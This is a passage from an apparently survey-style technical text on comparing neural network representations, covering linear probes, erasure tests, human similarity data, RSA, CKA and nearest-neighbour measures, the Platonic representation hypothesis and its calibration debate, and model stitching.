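$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat{y}$ gives a probability for each label. A rotation of the layer doesn't matter here, because the weights $W$ can undo it. The classifiers that Denning and colleagues trained to detect who did what to whom were probes. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016 and traces the approach to work that year on subject-verb agreement in LSTMs, an older design that carries a running state through the text.

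High accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used them on 25 Transformers, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense, and its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". For the control, they gave each word form a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

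$$\mathrm{Sel}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

In English, linear probes identified inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer, and selectivity across models and languages was about 0.4 to 0.6. Accuracy on base forms began at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell in later layers, with selectivity near zero throughout. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations explain most of the early accuracy on base forms. However, finding the base form is almost the same as looking up each word, much like the control task, so low selectivity is weak evidence that the activations lack information about the word's identity. More powerful probes scored slightly higher on base forms but were less selective, so some of their advantage probably came from memorisation.

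Other studies use the same labels on different architectures. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained probes to recover the number at each position of a short sequence from a network's final state. The probes were almost perfect on simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions on LSTMs and the related GRUs.

Jiang trained small Transformers, two versions of Mamba, LSTMs and GRUs on several tasks. In Parity, the model reads 0s and 1s and outputs after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it reads brackets and outputs how many are open. On Parity, probes recovered the answer poorly from the early layers of Mamba and the recurrent networks and almost perfectly from the last layer, while in the Transformer their accuracy rose gradually with depth. On Dyck, probes recovered the answer perfectly from the Transformer's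 first layer, while their accuracy rose gradually in the other models. The pattern across layers therefore depended on the task as well as the architecture, which testing on only one task would not have shown.

The result also depends on where in the model the probe reads. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), probes of a frozen Mamba-130M classified the sentiment of sentences with 84.4% accuracy from an average over the tokens and 79.0% from the final state. When probes judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers had a correlation of 0.253 with the right answers using the average and zero using the final state. The location also matters in transformers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports an average accuracy on Bulgarian shop reviews of 50.2% from the final layer, 56.3% from 60% of the way through the model, and 59.0% from a different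 point at that same depth.

Software can make matching points hard to find. Mamba code returns a block's output separately from the running total it will be added to, so a researcher who saves only the total misses that block's output. Jiang found that this omission changes the activations by 31% in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end.

### Information that a model holds but may not use

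A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. A common test is to ablate the direction that the probe found. If $\hat{w}$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat{w})\hat{w}$$

and checks whether the model gets worse. Jiang shows that this test often fails because the information survives. Suppose a layer stores an answer $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The model's accuracy may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy it uses, but neither result shows whether it needs $y$.

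The trained models behaved much like this. On Parity, a probe of Mamba's last layer had an accuracy of 0.987, and a new probe trained after the ablation had 0.988. Jiang therefore used a method called iterative nullspace projection, which removes one direction, trains a new probe, removes the direction that it finds, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Elazar and colleagues had already used this kind of erasure in 2021 to test what language models need, under the name "amnesic probing". Jiang added a comparison with the removal of random directions, since deleting enough of any layer will damage a model. On Dyck, removing 32 directions had these effects:

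| Architecture | Loss after removing directions found by probes | Loss after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 |

A loss of 1 means that accuracy fell to chance. Removing random directions hurt the LSTM far more than Mamba, so their similar losses when the information was erased don't show that they depend on it equally. On Parity and a third task, removing one direction had caused a loss of less than 5%, but full erasure caused a loss of 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture.

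Erasure also has limits, because it targets what a linear probe can detect and a model may store the same information in another form. In one Mamba run on Parity, probes performed at chance after Jiang removed 23 directions, yet the model still solved the task. In larger models the erasure was often incomplete, and results varied widely between training runs. The layer where a probe is most accurate may also differ from the one where ablation does the most damage. For Pythia-160M on Dyck, probe accuracy peaked after the twelfth and last block, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage after the eighth.

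### Human judgements of similarity

Instead of labels, researchers can use people's judgements as the reference. In the THINGS odd-one-out dataset, people saw three photographs at a time and chose the one that fitted least. The dataset has 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 photographs. To get choices from a vision model, researchers compute a similarity $S$ between the activations for each pair of images. The probability that the model picks image $a$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

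$$P(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how random the choices are. If a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, each has a similarity of 0 to a hammer, and $T=1$, the model picks the hammer 79% of the time.

The similarities can come straight from the model's activations $X$. They predict human choices better if researchers first fit a matrix $W$ that reweights and mixes the activations, so that

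$$S=XWW^{\top}X^{\top}.$$

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) asked whether the model that predicts best after such fitting is the one most like the source of the data. Nobody knows the right answer for human data, so they made artificial data for which they knew it.

They began with 20 vision models of varied designs and fitted each to human choices. They also set $T$ so that each model's choices were about as variable as people's. Then they had one model generate choices, fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and checked which best predicted choices about new images. If the method worked perfectly, the model that generated the data would always predict best. Each model was the generator for 30 random samples of images, making 600 tests for each amount of data.

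With a few thousand choices for fitting, the right model won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000 choices, typical of a small experiment, it won less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, the rate stayed below 80%. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, the rate levelled off near 70%. Identifying only the type of architecture, convolutional or Transformer, succeeded 70.3% of the time.

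The errors were systematic. One model, a ResNet-50 from OpenAI's CLIP project, often came out as the best match for data that another model had generated. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Much of the problem came from the fitting, which pulled all the models towards the same human arrangement of the images. The models that changed most during fitting tended to generate choices that the other models could predict well.

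Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify but lowered the accuracy of predictions about people. With the most flexible fitting, several models came close to the best accuracy that human variability allows, and none was significantly better than all the others. If a convolutional network and a Transformer both predict people well after fitting, that is poor evidence that they resemble each other.

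### Brain recordings

To compare a model with a brain, researchers usually record brain responses to a set of images, run the same images through the model, and fit weights that predict each recorded response from the model's activations. They then test the predictions on images left out of the fitting. Avitan and Golan cite reports that very different networks predict brain responses equally well after such fitting.

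They also describe a 2023 test by Han and colleagues that used one network's activations in place of brain data. Linear regression identified most of the networks correctly, but not all. When the right network was among the candidates, a similarity measure with no fitted weights always ranked it first. When the right network was missing, the measure had trouble telling whether the data came from a convolutional network or a Transformer. The right network is always missing in real research, because no candidate is the brain itself, and real recordings also contain noise that the test data did not. Results are better for some other questions. For example, Schütt and colleagues told areas of the cortex apart in realistic data using representational similarity analysis, which compares how two systems arrange the same inputs.

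Avitan and Golan caution that their recovery rates do not apply to brain data. A brain recording contains many continuous measurements per image, while a person's answer in the odd-one-out task is a single choice. It is therefore still unclear how often brain comparisons favour the wrong model.

### Human categories in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) compares how language models and people group things into categories. The human data come from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, combined into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories. The studies also recorded how typical of its category people judged each item to be (a robin, for example, is a typical bird). Shani and colleagues took the embedding of each item from more than 30 language models, clustered the embeddings, and compared the clusters with the human categories.

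The match was better than chance for every model, and BERT-large did as well as many far larger models. Embeddings that reflect typicality should place "robin" closer to "bird" than they place an unusual bird, but the correlations between this closeness and human typicality ratings were mostly modest.

The third finding, that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, is less secure. Shani and colleagues score a set of categories by

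$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\log_2 N-\frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}_{\text{distortion}},$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $n_c$ the number in category $c$, and $\sigma_c^2$ the spread of their embeddings around the category's average. Lower is better. Eight items in two equal categories have a complexity of $3-2=1$ bit. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the clustering method, k-means, works by minimising exactly this distortion, and the formula measures the spread of human categories in the model's embeddings too. The human categories were therefore at a disadvantage from the start.

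The study also used only the input embeddings, taken before the model processes any context. This makes the items comparable with single words shown to people, and the same test would work on Mamba, but it leaves out nearly all of a model's computation. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that similarity scores can change with the layer and with whether a category is represented by its name or by an average of examples. They argue that a good fit to human behaviour needs support from tests where rival explanations predict different results.

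### What a human vocabulary leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that a model may have concepts for which people have no word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives an example from chess. Researchers had found traces of familiar ideas such as king safety in chess programs. Schut and colleagues instead searched DeepMind's AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked, which a probe for king safety would not have found, and taught some of them to four leading grandmasters.

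Familiar labels can also encourage people to see a model as more humanlike than it is. OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a new name for whatever it represents, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They expect such differences to grow as models become more capable than people.

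The argument for a fixed vocabulary is that it makes scores comparable. Bau and colleagues call their overlap score "comparable across networks" for this reason, but they accept that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. Concepts can also go uncounted because they score below the cut-off. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes its learned detectors as appearing to respond to one concept each, but some score below 0.04.

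This reply supports some conclusions better than others. If two networks both have units that overlap strongly with lamps, the shared label is a sound basis for comparing them. A lower total of matched labels is harder to interpret, because the network may have fewer concepts or its concepts may fit human words less well. Bau and colleagues' rotation lowered the total without removing any information.

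A language model can instead write a free-text description of each unit after reading the text that activates the unit most. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that such descriptions vary with the prompt and with the model that writes them. In an early study of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, for predicting the neuron's activations. Comparing two models would also require deciding whether "legal clauses" in one is the same concept as "contract language" in the other.

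Hewitt and colleagues prefer to coin words for a model's concepts. They trained a new word embedding to stand for a model's own notion of a good response, which people can use in prompts. But an embedding trained for one model has no set meaning in another, so researchers would have to translate it before using it to compare two models.

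## Comparing how models arrange the same inputs

A pairwise measure of arrangement checks whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. It requires neither human labels nor matched parts, and the two models can have different numbers of activations. A rotation of one model's axes, like those between the training runs in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, does not affect the result because it leaves the distances between inputs unchanged.

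With language models, researchers usually average the activations over all the tokens of a text, so the models' tokenizers don't have to match. They also have to choose which inputs to use and which layer of each model to compare, and much of the recent argument about these measures is about those two choices.

### Three measures of arrangement

Let $X$ be a table with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each of the $d_x$ activations in one layer of the first model. Let $Y$ be the same kind of table for one layer of the second model, with the inputs in the same order and $d_y$ columns.

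Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience. For each model, the researcher computes a dissimilarity $D(i,j)$ for every pair of inputs, such as the distance between their rows, and ranks the pairs. RSA is the correlation between the two rankings:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}\,D_X(i,j),\ \mathrm{rank}\,D_Y(i,j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

Some researchers correlate the dissimilarities themselves instead of their ranks.

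Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher computes $K=XX^{\top}$, which holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and $L=YY^{\top}$ for the second. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*).

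Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) looks only at what is close. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in each model, the score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k=\frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose model A places four inputs at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the corners of a square. Model B has three activations and places the same inputs at ⅓(2, 2, 1), ⅓(−2, 1, 2), ⅓(−2, −2, −1) and ⅓(2, −1, −2). None of B's activations matches one of A's, but B's points form a square of the same size, so its table of inner products is the same as A's table $K$. If B's first two inputs then exchange places, its table becomes $L'$:

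$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\\-1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&-1\\0&1&-1&0\\0&-1&1&0\\-1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the exchange, CKA is 8/8 = 1. Afterwards the two tables have nonzero entries in common only on the diagonal, and CKA is 4/8 = 0.5. The three measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Original order | First two inputs exchanged | Average over all 24 pairings |
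|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| mKNN with $k=2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The CKA of 0.5 here is lower than the average from pairing the corners at random, so it shouldn't be read as partial agreement. The entire score comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices, where each input is compared with itself. RSA leaves out the diagonal, and its average over random pairings is zero.

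With ordinary distances, all three scores stay the same if one model's points rotate, reflect, shift or grow by a common factor. Stretching the points in one direction can change all three. (Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation, including a stretch.)

The measures disagree when distances change but keep their order. If one model places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 9, the pairs have the same ranking by distance and every input has the same nearest neighbour. RSA and mKNN are both 1, while CKA is 0.95. With many inputs the gap can be far larger. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA can come close to zero even when two models agree on the order of all distances. The paper also ranks claims of agreement by strength. Models with the same distances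 up to scale have the same order of distances, and models with the same order have the same neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse.

### Which measures recognise related models

One way to choose between measures is to test them on models whose relationships are known. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, took 35 vision models, all trained on the same ImageNet dataset, and grouped them into families by architecture and training method. A good measure should give higher scores within families than between them. They summarised the separation as

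$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average similarity and $\sigma^2$ its variance. If similarities average 0.9 within families and 0.6 between them, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, then $d'$ is 3.

RSA had the highest $d'$ of the single measures, at 3.95, followed closely by linear CKA at 3.91. Their similar scores are unsurprising, since CKA is mathematically equivalent to a suitably centred form of RSA. Soft matching, which pairs individual units across models and lets one unit correspond to several, scored 3.59. Linear predictivity, which fits the linear map that best predicts one model's activations from the other's, did worse. Avitan and Golan similarly found that, with human choices, flexible fitting made it harder to tell which model had produced the data.

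Wu and colleagues also merged the measures into a single network of similarities, which separated the families more sharply than any one measure. The same approach gave a clearer grouping of ten visual regions in brain scans of four people.

Judging measures by how well they separate model families is convenient, but it favors measures that detect any trace of a model's origins, including traces with no effect on how the model works. A measure that rates a convolutional network and a Transformer as similar may be missing a real difference or detecting something they share. The study also left out mKNN, the measure on which the best-known claim about convergence depends.

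### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks approach a common representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, whether that data is text, images or sound. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main evidence, an experiment by Huh and colleagues. They took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and computed mKNN with $k=10$. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with the vision model DINOv2. The trend was weak when measured with CKA.

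The overlap was far above chance but small in absolute terms, so the case for convergence rests mainly on the upward trend. In a rerun by Koepke and colleagues, DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B had a score of 0.135, which means they shared on average 1.35 of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours.

### How width and depth raise the score

Gröger and colleagues argue that much of the trend in measures such as CKA comes from model size itself. Stronger models usually have wider layers, and width raises CKA even between unrelated models. To see why, take the table of covariances between one model's activations and the other's,

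$$C=\frac{1}{n-1}X^{\top}Y,$$

with the column averages already subtracted. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared entries of $C$, times a constant. Suppose the two models are unrelated, and their activations are all independent with variance 1. Each entry of $C$ then averages zero, but its square averages $1/(n-1)$, because a finite sample always contains some accidental correlation. Since $C$ has $d_xd_y$ entries,

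$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2=\frac{d_xd_y}{n-1},$$

where $\|C\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. With 1,024 inputs and two layers of width 768, this is about 577. Dividing by the denominator of CKA leaves a score of about 0.43 for two tables of random numbers.

Real activations are correlated with one another, so what matters is how many directions they effectively vary in. Shi and colleagues give the exact average of CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

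$$\frac{\sqrt{P_XP_Y}}{n-1},\qquad P_X=\frac{\big(\sum_i K_{ii}\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}.$$

$P_X$ is the effective number of directions. For the square it is 2, which gives the 0.67 in the table. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.10 for two layers that each vary in 100 effective directions and 0.49 for two that each vary in 500.

Width also inflates CKA between models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues construct a case in which the true CKA is fixed, at 0.25 for example, and prove that the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays the same.

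Nearest neighbours behave differently. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one model has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other, so the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mKNN}_k]=\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

For $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01 regardless of layer width. RSA also stayed near zero in the simulations of unrelated representations.

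Depth adds a second problem. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best score. A model with 12 layers and one with 24 offer 288 pairs, and doubling both depths gives 1,152. The more pairs there are, the higher the best one will be by luck. If chance scores have an average of at most $\mu$ and a typical spread of $\sigma$, the expected best of $M$ pairs is at most about

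$$\mu+C_0\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

with $C_0$ a constant. The growth is slow, but deeper models are usually wider too, so the two effects add up.

### Correcting the score by shuffling

The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose is to measure the chance level for each pair of models and subtract it. It works with any similarity measure that has a known maximum:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the best, $s$.
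2. Shuffle the inputs in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and find the best score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Add the real score to the list of shuffled ones and find the threshold $c$ that only the top 5% exceed.
4. Report the calibrated score, which for a measure with a maximum of 1 is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

If the best CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.45, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.27. Shuffling changes which inputs are matched across the two models but preserves their width, depth, and all other properties of their activations. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best score does not work, because the best of many pairs can still score high by chance.

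They applied this to the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, with 12 language models and 17 vision models, for 204 combinations. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability. They used a smaller set of models for the Procrustes figure, which measures how well one representation fits the other after the best rotation.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
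|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend towards global agreement largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. A version of CKA sensitive only to exact distances between very close inputs showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how far apart they are. They named it after Aristotle, Plato's student, because he wrote about relations between things.

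All 204 combinations showed more similarity than chance under both CKA and mKNN, so the models do agree globally to some extent, but there is little sign that this agreement grows with capability. All the models are Transformers, so the experiment tests whether representations stay similar when the data and training objective change, and is weak evidence about what happens when the architecture changes.

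Shi and colleagues dispute even the finding about the trend. The chance level of CKA is highest for the layers with the largest number of effective directions, which may not be the layers where two models agree best. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, those high-chance layers set the threshold. For example, if a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one has 0.60 and 0.50, calibration turns their scores into 0.29 and 0.20, so the larger model now looks less similar. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between similarity and size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

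One result from Gröger and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this account. Unbiased CKA already has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should barely affect it. But its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. The choice of layer probably explains part of the lost trend, but perhaps not all of it.

### Relations and distances

mKNN and CKA differ in two ways, and comparing their results does not separate the two. mKNN is local and concerns which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical distances or inner products. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these differences with a global measure that does not compare distances between models. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of $n-1$ links that joins all $n$ inputs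 with the smallest total length. If the inputs form two distant clusters, each input's nearest neighbours may all be in its own cluster, but the tree must include a link between the clusters. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

After calibration, this score also rose with capability across the same 204 combinations of models, and its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on global relations as well as local ones.

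They then added distances back gradually. They rescaled each model's distances to a common range and gave each shared link a weight of

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. The results, as a share of the score without weights, were as follows:

| $\tau$ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Score left, neighbours | Score left, tree links |
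|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall because the weights can only lower them. Their correlation with capability also weakened, for both neighbours and tree links, which is better evidence. You et al. tested this with rank correlations, which do not shrink merely because the scores do.

The claim about global relations is weaker than the claim about distances. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up at least half of the tree. In the vision and language models they studied, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree score therefore largely measures the same thing as mKNN with $k=1$, which would also explain the correlation of 0.968. The trees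 shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these shared links increases with model size.

### Coarse and fine neighbourhoods

How close a "local" neighbour is depends on the size of the collection. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, and in such a small collection the nearest picture to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections. With 15 million images and captions, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. In a collection that large, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

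The score stayed stable when $k$ was set to 1% of the collection's size. Among a million inputs, the link between the score and language-model strength also vanished at $k=10$ and returned at 1%. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the fact that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the collection grows. But pairs of models that worked with the same medium, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the shorter distances alone can't explain why the score between images and text collapsed.

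The detail might be missing only because the captions were short. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. It reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured with RSA. According to the researchers, the results differ because a few broad directions of variation dominate CKA, while RSA takes account of the full ordering of the pairs.

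The trend may also be ending. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and extended the original trend line to the recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted these models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than their average similarity did. On two older tests of language modelling and common sense, the trend partly continued.

### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

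Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for shared neighbours. They suppose that each input has a small number of attributes, the same for every model, and that a model represents the input by adding up one direction per attribute:

$$f(x)=A\,\big(z(x)\circ m(x)\big)+\eta.$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of 0s and 1s recording which attributes $x$ has, $m(x)$ is how strongly the model represents each one, the columns of $A$ are the directions, and $\eta$ is noise. Only $z(x)$ is the same for all models. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the similarity of two inputs depends mainly on the attributes they share.

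Three pictures might have four attributes each. The first shows a dog, grass, a ball and a fence. The second has a tree instead of the fence, and the third shares only the dog with the first. In a model that represents every attribute equally strongly, the first picture has a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the second and 0.25 to the third. In a model that represents dogs twice as strongly as anything else, the similarities are 0.86 and 0.57. The second picture is the nearest neighbour of the first in both models, but the distances differ.

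To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models, and computed mKNN on the resulting features. Agreement across models was usually higher for these features than for the original activations, especially between images and text. Subtracting each model's average activation also raised agreement for every pair. In a separate test on English words, agreement across language models and text-embedding models was higher for common words than for rare ones. It varied with word frequency as expected if noise shrinks when a model is trained on more examples, and this pattern held when they limited the test to single-token words or to one part of speech.

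These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Sparse autoencoders are designed to represent activations as sums of a few directions, so they will find such directions to some extent in any model. The largest models in the study also had only 4 billion parameters. A difference in training objective could produce the same pattern on its own. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, two learners trained on the same relations with different objectives rank distances in the same order but differ in the distances themselves, so they agree on neighbours but not on geometry.

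Gröger, You and Bangachev and their colleagues all find that models are more alike in which inputs they group together than in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues limit this similarity to neighbourhoods, while You and colleagues extend it to links that span the whole set. Bangachev and colleagues trace it to common attributes. If they are right, strong models would share neighbours, but their overall geometry could differ.

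The sharpest disagreement is over whether wider models are really more alike. Gröger and colleagues attribute the higher CKA of wide models mostly to a statistical artifact of having many activations and few inputs. Bangachev and colleagues think the similarity is real, because extra dimensions let attribute directions interfere less with one another, and they did find less overlap between the directions in wider models. Both effects could exist at once. But calibration by shuffling removes only chance similarity, so a real gain from width should remain, and Gröger and colleagues found little sign of one in CKA. If Shi and colleagues are right about the choice of layers, that test would need to be repeated with the layers fixed in advance. Even a clear result would be about geometry only, not about whether one model could use another's activations.

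## Testing whether one model can use another's activations

Model stitching joins the first layers of one model to the last layers of another and measures how well the combination works. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method for image networks in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general way of comparing models. To stitch model A into model B, researchers take these steps:

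1. Freeze both models so that their weights cannot change.
2. Run A on an input up to layer $k$ and take its activations.
3. Pass them through a small trainable map $s$, whose output has the same format as B's activations after layer $\ell$.
4. Let B's remaining layers finish the computation.
5. Train only the map, usually to make the final answers correct, and test the stitched model on new inputs.

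The stitching penalty is the loss in performance compared with B on its own:

$$\text{penalty}=\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}\big[B_{>\ell}(s(A_{\le k}(x)))\big]-\mathcal{L}\big[B(x)\big].$$

If B alone gets 5% of answers wrong and the stitched model gets 7% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means that B gets fewer answers wrong with A's early layers than with its own.

A stitch can work perfectly between the two XOR networks described earlier, even though they compute XOR differently. Version A subtracts its "both are on" unit from its "at least one input is on" unit, while version B adds its "only left" and "only right" units. A map from A to B can subtract A's second unit from its first, put the result in B's "only left" unit, and set B's "only right" unit to zero.

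| Inputs (left, right) | A's hidden units | B's own hidden units | What the map gives B | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The penalty is zero for this map and for a similar one from B to A. Yet A's activations are identical for the second and third inputs, so no map could recover from them which of the two was on. B's hidden units carry that information, but B's output doesn't depend on it.

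### Why the map has to be simple

Stitching needs a map, because without one it would fail even between two copies of one network that differ only in the order of their neurons. But a very powerful map could learn the task itself, so stitching would succeed between almost any two models. Bansal and colleagues therefore used a single linear map, applied separately at each position in an image or to each token in a Transformer. As a check, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. When they also trained B's remaining layers, the test could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

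A linear probe is just as simple, but it has to read the answer directly from the layer. With a stitch, B's later layers process the activations further, so it also works on early layers, where the answer is not yet linearly readable.

Bansal and colleagues found that image networks with the same architecture but different random starts could be stitched at every layer with at most 3 points of extra error. Networks trained with labels could be stitched to networks trained without them with at most 5 points of extra error. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the extra error never exceeded 3 points. Unlike CKA, stitching can give a different result when the two networks swap roles. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but layers from the narrow network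 did not improve the wide one.

They took these results to support the view that successful networks are very similar inside. But the networks they paired shared an architecture, and they warned that stitching different architectures requires a careful choice of map. *Model Stitching* extends the method to layers of different shapes in different architectures. In principle, the method could also join a Transformer to a Mamba model if both split text into the same tokens, since both pass one list of numbers per token from block to block.

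### Stitches between models that use different information

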